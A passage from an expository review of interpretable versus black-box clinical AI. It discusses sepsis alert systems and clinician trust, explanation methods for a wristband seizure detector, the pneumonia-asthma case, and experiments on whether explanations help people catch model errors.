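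It also produces many false alarms. At the 60% setting, a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. At Michigan, 13% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, barely more than the 12% in the 2021 study of the first version, so a nurse there might not notice that the software had improved. The two studies defined sepsis differently, however. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 still used the old one.

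Despite its poor accuracy, the first version of the Epic score was useful in some places. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, mention a small randomised trial at one centre, in which patients whose care included the score spent more days alive and out of hospital. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% once alerts began. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes, and greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

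### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke had already tried alerts based on a readable score. Pop-ups appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the alerts. These seem to have been the same automated NEWS alerts that failed to improve outcomes in the 2019 study from the previous section.

Its replacement, Sepsis Watch, is a recurrent neural network that estimates every hour whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis within four hours. The developers trained it on about 42,000 hospital stays. In tests on past patients, it detected more cases early than any of the clinical scores or simpler models they compared it with. The developers did not try to explain its outputs. A one-page information sheet for staff, modelled on a drug label, stated that the model was not interpretable and gave no rationale for high scores.

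Sendak and colleagues, who built and studied the system, defend this choice. They argue that knowing why a score is high would rarely change what a doctor does next, because US rules require much the same treatment for sepsis whatever its cause. They also point out that doctors rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how the tests work. This comparison is only partly convincing, because regulators check that laboratory tests are reliable, and only 20% of the network's high-risk alerts were correct at the chosen threshold.

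The team focused on the people who would use the system. Clinicians reviewed the data and past cases to help set the threshold. The developers presented successes and failures at staff meetings, then ran the software for three months without acting on its alerts. Four clinical experts who had helped with the design used it first and later trained others. A committee of doctors, nurses and managers met every month to deal with complaints.

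They also changed who received the alerts. A nurse from the rapid response team watches a tablet that shows high-risk patients, reads each patient's chart and phones the emergency doctor. The doctor decides whether to treat, and the nurse then checks that each step of the treatment happens. These checks mattered because the hospital's clinicians believed that most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up after the condition was recognised.

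Duke successfully replaced a readable score, which had failed, with an unreadable network. This counts against the idea that clinicians will only accept a model they can read, but it doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because the network was also more accurate and the phone calls replaced the pop-ups at the same time. Boussina and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet reported patient outcomes for Sepsis Watch.

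### TREWS and the value of a confirmed alert

Roy Adams and colleagues followed patients at five sites while staff used Johns Hopkins University's Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) described the study as a step beyond earlier research, most of which had only analysed old records. According to Boussina and colleagues' summary, patients had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays when a clinician confirmed the alert.

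As in the first DeepCARS trial, staff decided which alerts got a response, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. The study is better evidence that alerts need a response than that TREWS itself saves lives.

A separate study, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, used interviews with 13 doctors and seven nurses at a community hospital to examine how clinicians came to trust the system. All 20 had used TREWS for at least six months. They saw it as a partner that supported their judgement, and they valued keeping the final decision. They could come to trust it through experience and the endorsement of experts, without a deep understanding of machine learning. All of them were regular users, so the interviews provide little evidence about clinicians who had given up on the alerts.

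### COMPOSER, a network that can decline to judge

A deep network normally gives a risk estimate for any patient, even one very unlike those in its training data. COMPOSER, developed at the University of California San Diego, first checks whether its training data included enough similar cases. If not, it labels the patient "indeterminate" and gives no sepsis prediction.

The check uses a method called conformal prediction. In its basic form, the software keeps a set of *m* earlier patients and gives each a number $a_i$ for how unusual their data are. It calculates the same number, *a*, for the new patient and then works out

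$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of earlier patients with } a_i \ge a)}{m+1}$$

Suppose 19 of 999 earlier patients are at least as unusual as the new one. Then *p* is 20/1,000, or 2%. If the hospital has set the limit at 5%, the software makes no prediction. As long as new patients come from the same population as the stored ones, this will happen for at most about 5% of them. A sudden rise in that share would be a warning that the population had changed.

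The method is meant to earn trust by withholding the predictions most likely to be wrong, and in an earlier test it reportedly reduced false alarms by 75%. However, an unusual patient gets no prediction, and staff may find the same patient hard to diagnose. Withholding predictions also does not explain the alerts that remain.

Boussina and colleagues studied patients with sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments, comparing 5,065 treated before COMPOSER was introduced with 1,152 treated in the five months afterwards. In the later group, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model based on earlier trends predicted that 11.4% would have died without the software, which implies that it saved 22 lives. The 95% interval for the reduction was 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points.

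More than half of that benefit depends on the prediction. At the actual death rate before COMPOSER, 10.3%, the later group would have had only about nine more deaths than it did, a difference that could easily be chance. The prediction may be right, since it allowed for seasonal effects and the later period ran from December to April. But deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and there was no comparison group during the same months. Sepsis deaths fell while more patients received the full recommended treatment (53% instead of an expected 48%), which is promising but not conclusive evidence.

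The nurses' behaviour is perhaps more relevant to trust. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" for more than half of the alerts and closed only 5.9% without responding. This is very different from what happened with the pop-ups at Duke, and the small number of alerts must be part of the reason.

### What clinicians hold against the alerts

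The most detailed account of distrust comes from Duke. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews from early 2019 with eight of the nurses who ran Sepsis Watch and seven of the emergency doctors they phoned. Four of the 15 had helped to develop the programme. The nurses praised its accuracy and overwhelmingly preferred it to tools such as NEWS, but the doctors trusted it less. Neither group could see how the network worked, so opacity alone can't explain why they disagreed.

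Their different jobs probably explain why nurses and doctors viewed Sepsis Watch differently. The nurses had thorough training, saw figures on the programme's success and enjoyed the new role, which one of them preferred to turning and cleaning patients on a ward. The doctors mostly encountered Sepsis Watch through phone calls that interrupted their other work.

One complaint was about false alarms and missed cases. A doctor recalled calls about patients who had a flare-up of lung disease rather than sepsis, and at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call. Several doctors wanted to hear about cases that they had missed and the software had caught. Those cases would give them evidence of its accuracy that they could judge without knowing how the network worked.

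Late alerts also annoyed clinicians. One doctor claimed that every order for blood cultures led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. It was reasonable to suspect a link, because the definition of sepsis used to train the network required a blood culture order, along with signs of inflammation and organ failure, according to *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*. The doctor distrusted the network because it seemed to be reacting to these orders, and a readable model that relied on them would only have confirmed the suspicion. Duke later stopped requiring nurses to call doctors who had already started treatment or clearly ruled sepsis out.

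The lack of a visible reason bothered some doctors. They asked the nurses why a patient who didn't look septic was at high risk, and the nurses couldn't tell them. Nurses sometimes put off calling a doctor until more information appeared in the chart, which used up some of the time an early warning was supposed to gain. An explanation might have helped in these cases, because nothing about the patient supported the alert. Even so, doctors who doubted an alert said they sometimes watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner.

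A broader grievance is **having no say** in which tools hospitals introduce. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes nurses who have to work with untested ones. The report, based partly on focus groups with nurses, was published by the AI Now Institute and is openly critical of the industry. It calls AI "a marketing term" and opens with a fictional nurse whose shift combines the experiences of several real ones. It is useful evidence of what some nurses object to, but not of how many do. It examines scheduling, patient monitoring and charting software in depth, but not sepsis alerts, and it leaves out fixed scores such as MEWS, so it can't show whether nurses resent readable tools any less.

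Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, views the technology more favourably but has a similar concern. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, an interview with Hagland (2026), he worries that companies build tools without involving nurses and may add to nurses' work. He is excited about sepsis models because they can combine a slowly rising heart rate, a nurse's notes and an old medical record in ways that a person can't easily match.

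**Fear of blame** is the remaining reason. A Duke nurse said that doctors had at first asked whether the calls were a "lawsuit type of thing". They worried that they would face a malpractice claim if a patient they had decided not to treat developed sepsis. Wells and Park report that nurses often receive no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. A readable alert would leave doctors just as exposed to blame, and perhaps more so, since ignoring a warning that came with good reasons would be harder to justify.

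### How much of the distrust is about opacity

Most of these complaints would remain if a hospital replaced its neural network with an interpretable model of the same accuracy. The calls would still interrupt doctors, many would still concern patients who didn't have sepsis, and some would still come too late. Only the complaint about not knowing why a patient is at high risk is directly about opacity. This evidence suggests that opacity contributes to distrust at the bedside, but less than false alarms and badly timed alerts do.

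The two interview studies covered only 35 people at two hospitals, and neither compared clinicians who received explained alerts with clinicians who received unexplained alerts from the same model. People may also complain about interruptions because these are easier to describe than a general unease about software. The systems that staff accepted also had the support of committed teams. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* stresses how much Duke had to invest in training and relationships, and a hospital that switches on a purchased model without that work can't expect the same reception.

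Opacity did more harm when hospitals were choosing a model than at the bedside. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first model before independent researchers showed how poorly it could perform. Doctors and nurses had little use for its list of weights, but if Epic had published how it built the model, outside researchers could have spotted its use of billing codes and antibiotic data much sooner. Developers can be this open about a deep network too. Duke published its definition of sepsis and its test results for one, even though nobody can read the network itself.

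## Explaining a trained network: seizure detection from a wristband

Duke's developers did not try to explain their sepsis network. Many other researchers try to get both accuracy and an explanation by applying a post hoc method to an accurate network. Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, designed such a method for wristbands and tried it on epileptic seizures. The method splits the signals into components that a person can interpret, but the network itself remains a black box, despite the paper's title.

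### Why highlighted moments tell a doctor little

Post hoc methods for signals usually score each moment of a recording by its influence on the prediction, as integrated gradients did for the Salzburg stress detector. The user sees the recording with the high-scoring stretches coloured in. Of the 25 wearable studies that Abdelaal and colleagues reviewed, 16 relied mainly on visual explanations and only one used rules.

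Suppose a wristband raises a seizure alert and the display highlights 15 seconds of the heart-rate trace. The doctor can't tell whether the network responded to a high, rising or unsteady heart rate, or whether it would have responded without the arm movements at the same time. Highlighting a few seconds is also a poor way to show that the network relied on a property of the whole recording, such as an average heart rate of 120 beats a minute. Highlights are hard to summarise across patients too, because the twentieth second of one recording doesn't correspond to the twentieth second of another.

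### Splitting the signals into familiar parts

Kuschel and colleagues instead score whole components of a signal, which they chose from the research on wearables.

| Sensor | Components |
|---|---|
| Accelerometer | Average level (mostly gravity); ordinary movement; extreme movement |
| Heart rate | Average level; variability from one value to the next |
| Skin conductance | Average level; slow changes; quick responses |
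| Skin temperature | Average level; rises; falls |

The split has to be reversible, so that software can recombine the components into the original signal. The software can then weaken one component, rebuild the signal, feed it to the network and measure how the output changes. The network needs no retraining, and its accuracy stays the same.

Removing components can create impossible signals. A heart-rate trace with every component removed would read zero beats a minute, which never occurred in the training data, and the network's output might change for that reason alone. Each sensor therefore has a baseline component, the average of the training data, which is always kept at full strength. The other average levels in the table are measured from this baseline. A recording with all its other heart-rate components removed still has a flat but normal heart rate.

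### Removing whatever the network can do without

Each component has a weight between 0 and 1, and every weight starts at 1. The method then adjusts the weights in 200 small steps to minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i \; + \; p\,\max\bigl(0,\; |M(x_w)-M(x)| - m\bigr)$$

The first term is the average of the *d* weights, so shrinking any weight lowers it. In the second term, *M*(*x*) is the network's output for the original recording and *M*(*x*<sub>w</sub>) is its output for the recording rebuilt with the current weights. This term is zero if the two outputs differ by no more than the tolerance *m*, and otherwise equals *p* times the excess. Kuschel and colleagues set *m* to 0.01 and *p* to 25, which penalises even a small excess heavily.

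In the following made-up example, a network gives a recording a seizure probability of 0.950, and there are only three components.

| Heart-rate level | Movement | Temperature | Output | Average weight | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.950 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.948 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.941 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.33 | 6.00 | 6.33 |

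Temperature can be left out because the output barely changes without it. Removing movement as well lowers the output by 0.25, which is 0.24 above the tolerance, so the penalty is 25 × 0.24 = 6. The third row has the lowest loss of the four, so the explanation would be heart-rate level 1, movement 0.6, temperature 0.

The 0.6 means that the network would give nearly the same output if the movement were 40% weaker, not that movement accounts for 60% of the output. The method also searches for components that are enough to preserve the output, which may not include everything the network used. If heart rate and movement could each support the alert alone, the method might shrink one of them to zero, and a doctor would wrongly conclude that the network had not used it.

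### Fourteen volunteers and 61 seizures

The first test was deliberately easy. Fourteen volunteers wore an Empatica E4, the wristband from the Salzburg experiments, during seven and a half minutes of lying down and seven and a half minutes of a stepping exercise. An LSTM then classified 30-second recordings as one activity or the other. Kuschel and colleagues withheld the accelerometer data because it would have made the task trivial.

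The second test used recordings from 37 patients at Boston Children's Hospital who had a total of 61 tonic-clonic seizures, in which the whole body stiffens and jerks. The patients wore the wristband on a wrist or ankle while the hospital recorded them with video and EEG. A transformer, a network that compares all parts of a sequence with one another, classified one-minute recordings as seizure or no seizure. In both tests, the researchers used different people for training and evaluation.

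| Model | Source of the explanation | Lying or stepping: accuracy | Seizure: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network on the signals | Component weights | 99.0% | 87.8% |
| Smaller network on summary statistics | SHAP | 95.4% | 82.6% |
| Linear model on averaged components | The model itself | 81.1% | 63.6% |

Only the linear model is readable, and it did badly. Its poor result supports the view that raw signals don't suit simple formulas, but it is weak evidence against expert rules, because the model reduced each component to a single average and so lost the rhythm of the jerking. Kuschel and colleagues suggest separating rhythmic from irregular movement in future.

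The reported results probably overstate the deep networks' performance somewhat. In the first test, the researchers trained five networks for each group of volunteers and kept the one that performed best on the same people whose results they reported. The seizure test was also artificial, because it paired every seizure with an equally long seizure-free stretch from the same patient. For most patients, nearly all of the 1,440 minutes in a day are seizure-free, so a network that wrongly flagged 4% of those minutes would raise almost 60 false alerts a day.

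### What the explanations revealed

In the first test, heart-rate level had the largest average weight, at 0.52, followed by skin-conductance level at 0.14, as expected for people who are exercising. Individual recordings could differ from this average, such as one stepping recording in which skin conductance had a weight of 0.69 and heart rate 0.35.

For seizures, extreme movement (0.42) and heart-rate level (0.34) had the largest average weights, which also makes medical sense. Skin-temperature level had a weight of 0.13, although researchers have not established any skin-temperature sign of a seizure that a wristband could use. Kuschel and colleagues suspect a flaw in the data. For example, patients in the monitoring unit may have had their wrists under a blanket, and the seizure-free stretches came from randomly chosen times. A network that had partly learned to detect blankets would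 be less accurate elsewhere. The skin-temperature finding didn't show whether the data was flawed, but it was more useful than the others because it gave the developers something specific to check.

The explanations were less helpful for individual alerts. In one false alert, the patient's heart rate rose from 95 to 112 and there were two bursts of movement. For both this alert and a seizure that the network had correctly detected, the method gave weight to the level and variability of the heart rate and to extreme movement. It also gave weight to gravity for the false alert and to ordinary movement for the seizure. A doctor who saw only the two explanations would have had little basis for deciding which alert was false.

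Kuschel and colleagues also tested whether the weights matched the network's behaviour. Removing every component that the method rated unimportant changed none of the seizure classifications, but this result was close to guaranteed because the method discards components only when the output hardly changes. Removing the top-ranked component changed 9.7% of the classifications, and removing the top six changed 38.2%. For SHAP and the smaller network, the figures were 36.1% and 46.7%. The researchers conclude that the transformer relied on several components together, though another possible explanation is that the method was not very good at identifying the most important one.

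No doctors or patients took part in the evaluation, so it did not test the claim that such explanations build trust. The researchers have patent applications pending on explainable seizure monitoring.

### Rudin's case against explaining afterwards

Rudin objects that post hoc explanations only approximate the black box. An explanatory model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

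An explanation can correctly predict every output of a model and still give the wrong reason for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, and COMPAS may have used only those. Kuschel and colleagues' method is less prone to this error because it doesn't use a second model. It changes the input to the original network, so a component that the network ignores will lose its weight.

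Rudin's other main objection, which applies more strongly to their method, is that heat maps show where the relevant information is in a photograph but not how the network used it. The heat map explaining why a photograph shows a husky can look almost the same as the one explaining why it shows a flute. The similar explanations for the real seizure and the false alert have the same weakness. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, by Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), cites a finding that is even more awkward for the side it defends, that some explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained networks.

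Rudin's alternative is to put more work into interpretable models. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team made much larger improvements because they could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data. Rudin admits that this takes expertise many organisations lack.

### False assurance about single patients

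Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) go further, arguing in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that present methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or less bias when a clinician decides about an individual patient. They recommend testing models thoroughly, both on the developers' own data and elsewhere, and warn against requiring explanations for clinical use.

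A clinician cannot check whether an explanation is right for a particular patient and has to rely on intuition. A heat map that covers the diseased part of a lung does not prove that the network recognised the disease, though a clinician may assume it did. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports on a comparison in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating abnormalities in chest X-rays. The researchers concluded that the maps were not reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

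*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, by Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), replies that this problem mostly concerns images, since a single pixel means nothing by itself. A doctor who learns that a patient's glucose level drove a prediction, however, can judge whether that makes sense. The wristband components fall between these two cases. "Heart-rate level" is as clear as glucose, but "extreme movement" could be a seizure or a child playing the drums.

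Hatherley and colleagues argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful, and point out that doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement. They cite a study in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they were shown heat maps than when they were shown only the AI's output. This is compatible with the Harvard result, because a map can be worse than a radiologist at locating a lesion and still lead the radiologist to take a second look.

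There is more agreement about explanations for developers. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. Rudin thinks that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed this. Ghassemi also favours using explanations to audit models, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a 2020 talk. Developers can compare hundreds of explanations, collect more data and retrain the network, as Kuschel and colleagues could do to investigate the temperature signal. A doctor responding to a single alert from one patient can't do any of this. However, Hatherley and colleagues cite evidence that explanations sometimes miss false cues like "portable", so audits can fail too.

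Cinà and colleagues object to treating validation and explanation as alternatives. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and explanation can help researchers discard a medically implausible model before a trial starts. That is a good argument for doing both, but validation should come first if a hospital can afford only one. For the seizure detector, a few weeks of continuous recording from new patients would show how many false alerts it gives and how many seizures it misses, which explanations of single recordings cannot show.

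### Concept bottlenecks

Some designs build part of the explanation into the network. A concept bottleneck model first turns the signal into values for concepts that a person understands, such as "rhythmic jerking" or "fast heart rate", then makes its prediction from those values alone. A doctor who sees that the model has mistaken toothbrushing for jerking can correct that value and get a new prediction, which is impossible with a list of weights produced afterwards.

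The original version needs labels for every concept as well as for the outcome, a serious drawback when labels are scarce. It can also lose accuracy, because anything the concepts leave out never reaches the second stage. Another problem is leakage, in which the concept values come to encode extra information about the outcome during training. The value for "fast heart rate" might then partly encode whether the patient is having a seizure, which would make its name misleading.

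Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026) try to do without concept labels in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*. Their system, ConceptTime, first trains a network on unlabelled signals to predict each measurement from the earlier ones, along with a margin of uncertainty. For a single signal, the surprise at each moment is

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\left(\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

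Here μ is the predicted value, σ the uncertainty and *x* the actual measurement. If the network predicts a heart rate of 70 with an uncertainty of 10, and the real value is 80, the surprise is 2.8. With an uncertainty of 2, the same error gives a surprise of 13.2. ConceptTime cuts the signal where surprise is high, describes each segment by how it departed from the predictions, and sorts the segments into 8, 16 or 32 groups, which serve as the concepts. A small classifier then learns from the labels which sequences of concepts go with which outcome.

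With 1% of the labels, ConceptTime was about 98% accurate at distinguishing seizure from non-seizure EEGs, compared with 95.1% for InceptionTime, the black-box model that did poorly on ECGs in an earlier section. This is evidence that a model can be interpretable without losing accuracy or needing extra labels. ConceptTime's concepts are formed without outcome labels, so training can't encode the outcome in them. The model can also abstain when a recording's segments resemble none of its concepts, much as COMPOSER does with unusual patients.

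However, its concepts are less readable than the term suggests, because they are statistical groups without names, and a user has to work out what each one means from examples. The classifier that combines them is itself a small transformer with thousands of parameters. A doctor could see that a recording went from concept 5 to concept 12, but would still need an explanation of why that sequence indicates a seizure.

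### Whether attention weights are reasons

At each layer, a transformer updates its representation of every time step by taking a weighted average over all the time steps. The weights in this average, called attention weights, add up to 1. They look like a ready-made explanation because a large weight seems to show that a moment was important.

Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *HealthCAT* why this reading is unreliable. A network uses the same attention weights for a recording whatever the outcome being scored, so the weights can't show whether a moment counted for or against the prediction. A moment with a high weight may also have little effect on later calculations. HealthCAT, their transformer for wearable data, therefore multiplies the attention weights by a measure of how much each time step raises or lowers the score for a particular outcome. If 9 a.m. has an attention weight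 of 0.6 and an effect of 0.1, and 8 p.m. has a weight of 0.4 and an effect of 0.9, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, so 8 p.m. matters more despite its lower attention weight.

Yu and colleagues tested whether HealthCAT could predict, from a week of movement data, which of 206 Pacific Island adolescents had a healthy weight. It was 82.6% accurate, compared with 78.4% for an ordinary transformer. Predicting a healthy weight for everyone would have been about 74% accurate, and each test included only about 41 adolescents.

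Yu and colleagues checked the explanations by blanking out the hours with the lowest scores. When they kept only the top quarter, the F1 score was 0.76, against 0.63 for a random quarter, so the scores identify informative hours. But blanking just the lowest quarter reduced F1 from 0.82 to 0.73, a larger loss than blanking the lowest three quarters. They think the heavier blanking filtered out noise. Another possible explanation is that replacing the blanked hours with zeros produced recordings unlike any in the training data. Kuschel and colleagues introduced their baseline component to avoid this problem.

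These corrected scores are better evidence of what influenced the network than raw attention weights, but they don't justify acting on its output. For one adolescent, 40 to 50 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity at 9 a.m. counted strongly towards a prediction of healthy weight. *To explain or not to explain* warns against concluding from this that morning exercise would help other patients, because the explanation shows only a correlation that the network found. The adolescent may have had a sports lesson at that hour.

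## Whether people notice a model's mistakes when they can read it

The main safety argument for readable models is that people can find and fix their mistakes. The best-known example comes from a large 1990s research project that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

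The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also trained a rule learner, which was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

The rule reflected a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive.

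The researchers inferred that the neural networks contained the asthma pattern because the networks had learned from the same kind of data, but nobody found it there. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had discovered. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

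### Editing one term of a model

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with a generalised additive model. This is the same type of model as the Explainable Boosting Machine described earlier, which adds up a separate curve for each measurement. Their version also has terms for pairs of measurements:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

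Here *p* is the predicted risk of death, β₀ is a baseline and $f_j$ is the curve for measurement *j*. Each pair term $f_{ij}$ is a grid of scores, which people can view as a heat map. Pair terms are useful when one measurement changes how another affects risk. In these data, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients, which separate curves for age and cancer could not show. The software fits the single curves first, then searches for pairs that explain the remaining errors. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

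The dataset covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. On the 4,352 test patients, the additive model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the additive model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the original project. Using the readable model does not seem to have reduced accuracy for a table of clinical findings like this one, though the comparison included no modern deep network.

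The new model also learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how an expert could correct this. The baseline is −2.1 and the patient's other findings add 0.5.

| Asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| As learned: −0.4 | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Removed: 0 | −1.6 | 16.8% |
| Redrawn by an expert: +0.4 | −1.2 | 23.1% |

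The other terms stay the same. The model shows which term is wrong, but not what its value should be. Few of the asthma patients in the data went without intensive care, so the expert has to estimate how dangerous pneumonia would be for them without it.

Reading the other terms revealed more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, possibly because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve had no data between 40 and 120 beats a minute, because the dataset recorded normal heart rates as zero. The experts on the 1990s project also had readable models and plenty of time, but they had not recognised the problems with lung disease and chest pain.

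Size also limits what people can check. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its AUC of 0.78 matched that of boosted trees, but nobody could realistically review every term. They illustrated the model by showing the six most important terms for each of three patients.

Models for monitoring learn from the same kind of hospital records as the pneumonia models, which predicted risk only once, at admission. Ward staff treat the patients whose readings look worst, and when the treatment works, alarming readings become associated with survival in the records. A warning score trained on such records could learn to underrate the patients who most need prompt treatment. Its developers have a better chance of noticing this error if they can read the model.

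### Trust and justified reliance

The pneumonia researchers examined whole models before anyone used them on patients, but a nurse who gets an alert has only one output to judge. Readability then makes the model safer only if it helps the nurse follow correct alerts and reject false ones, which researchers call appropriate or justified reliance. Trust is a willingness to follow the model, whether or not that is justified. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that a persuasive explanation may be little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

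In an experiment, more trust in a model can look like better judgement. Suppose people follow a model's yes-or-no answers 70% of the time, whether the answers are right or wrong, and adding explanations raises this to 80% in both cases. Because there are only two possible answers, anyone who overrides a wrong one makes the correct decision.

| Model's answers that are right | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
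|---|---|---|
| 80 in 100 | 62 | 68 |
| 20 in 100 | 38 | 32 |

In both rows, people are no better at spotting errors than before. They do better in the first row only because the model is usually right. In two of the medical experiments described below, the AI was right about 80% of the time. Monitoring systems often give mostly false alerts. Only 20% of high-risk alerts from Duke's Sepsis Watch, for example, were correct. A hospital may still want staff to check more alerts, because missing a case of sepsis is much worse than an unnecessary check. But it could do that by telling staff to check every alert, without explaining the alerts.

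Two recent experiments examined how people responded to right and wrong AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the explanations' effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people could tell the two apart. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to follow the AI more often, but much of the increase came when the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy barely changed.

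### A visible model and an unusual apartment

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether it helps people to see the model itself, whereas most experiments test explanations of black boxes. In four randomised experiments, a total of 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that used either two or eight features of an apartment. Some participants saw how much the formula added for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. All groups saw the same predictions for nearly every apartment.

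In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they evidently understood it. But they did not follow its predictions for ordinary apartments any more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's price.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The difference, estimated from the published test statistics, was about 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.31). When the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices, it was about 0.34 (0.18 to 0.50). Both effects are modest, but they are in the opposite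 direction from the one expected under the safety argument.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people who saw the formula did worse at correcting the model's mistakes because the numbers in it drew their attention away from the apartment itself. The third experiment, with 999 people, fits this explanation. Participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula then made no difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again did worse without the warning, but with it both groups did better and no longer differed significantly.

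The experiments show that people can understand a model well and still miss its mistakes. They can't show that a readable warning score would make nurses less careful, because nurses know far more about patients than most people know about Manhattan property, and a price formula differs from an alert rule.

### Biased models and chest X-rays

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

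Each clinician then saw three cases with predictions from a sound model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. For example, a biased model might give anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The study randomly assigned clinicians to see either the predictions alone (231 people) or the predictions with a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model (226 people).

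| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound model and heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model and heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Accuracy with the biased model was 2.3 points higher when people saw the heat maps, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may have helped somewhat or not at all, but they almost certainly did not make up for the whole loss in accuracy.

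This result is stronger evidence against heat maps than against readable rules. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for patients over 80 could highlight low bone density. A clinician would have had to work out that the network was using weak bones as a sign of age, and age as a sign of pneumonia. A written rule such as "if aged 80 or over, predict pneumonia" would probably be much harder to overlook, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test any rules.

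### The same explanations for patients and doctors

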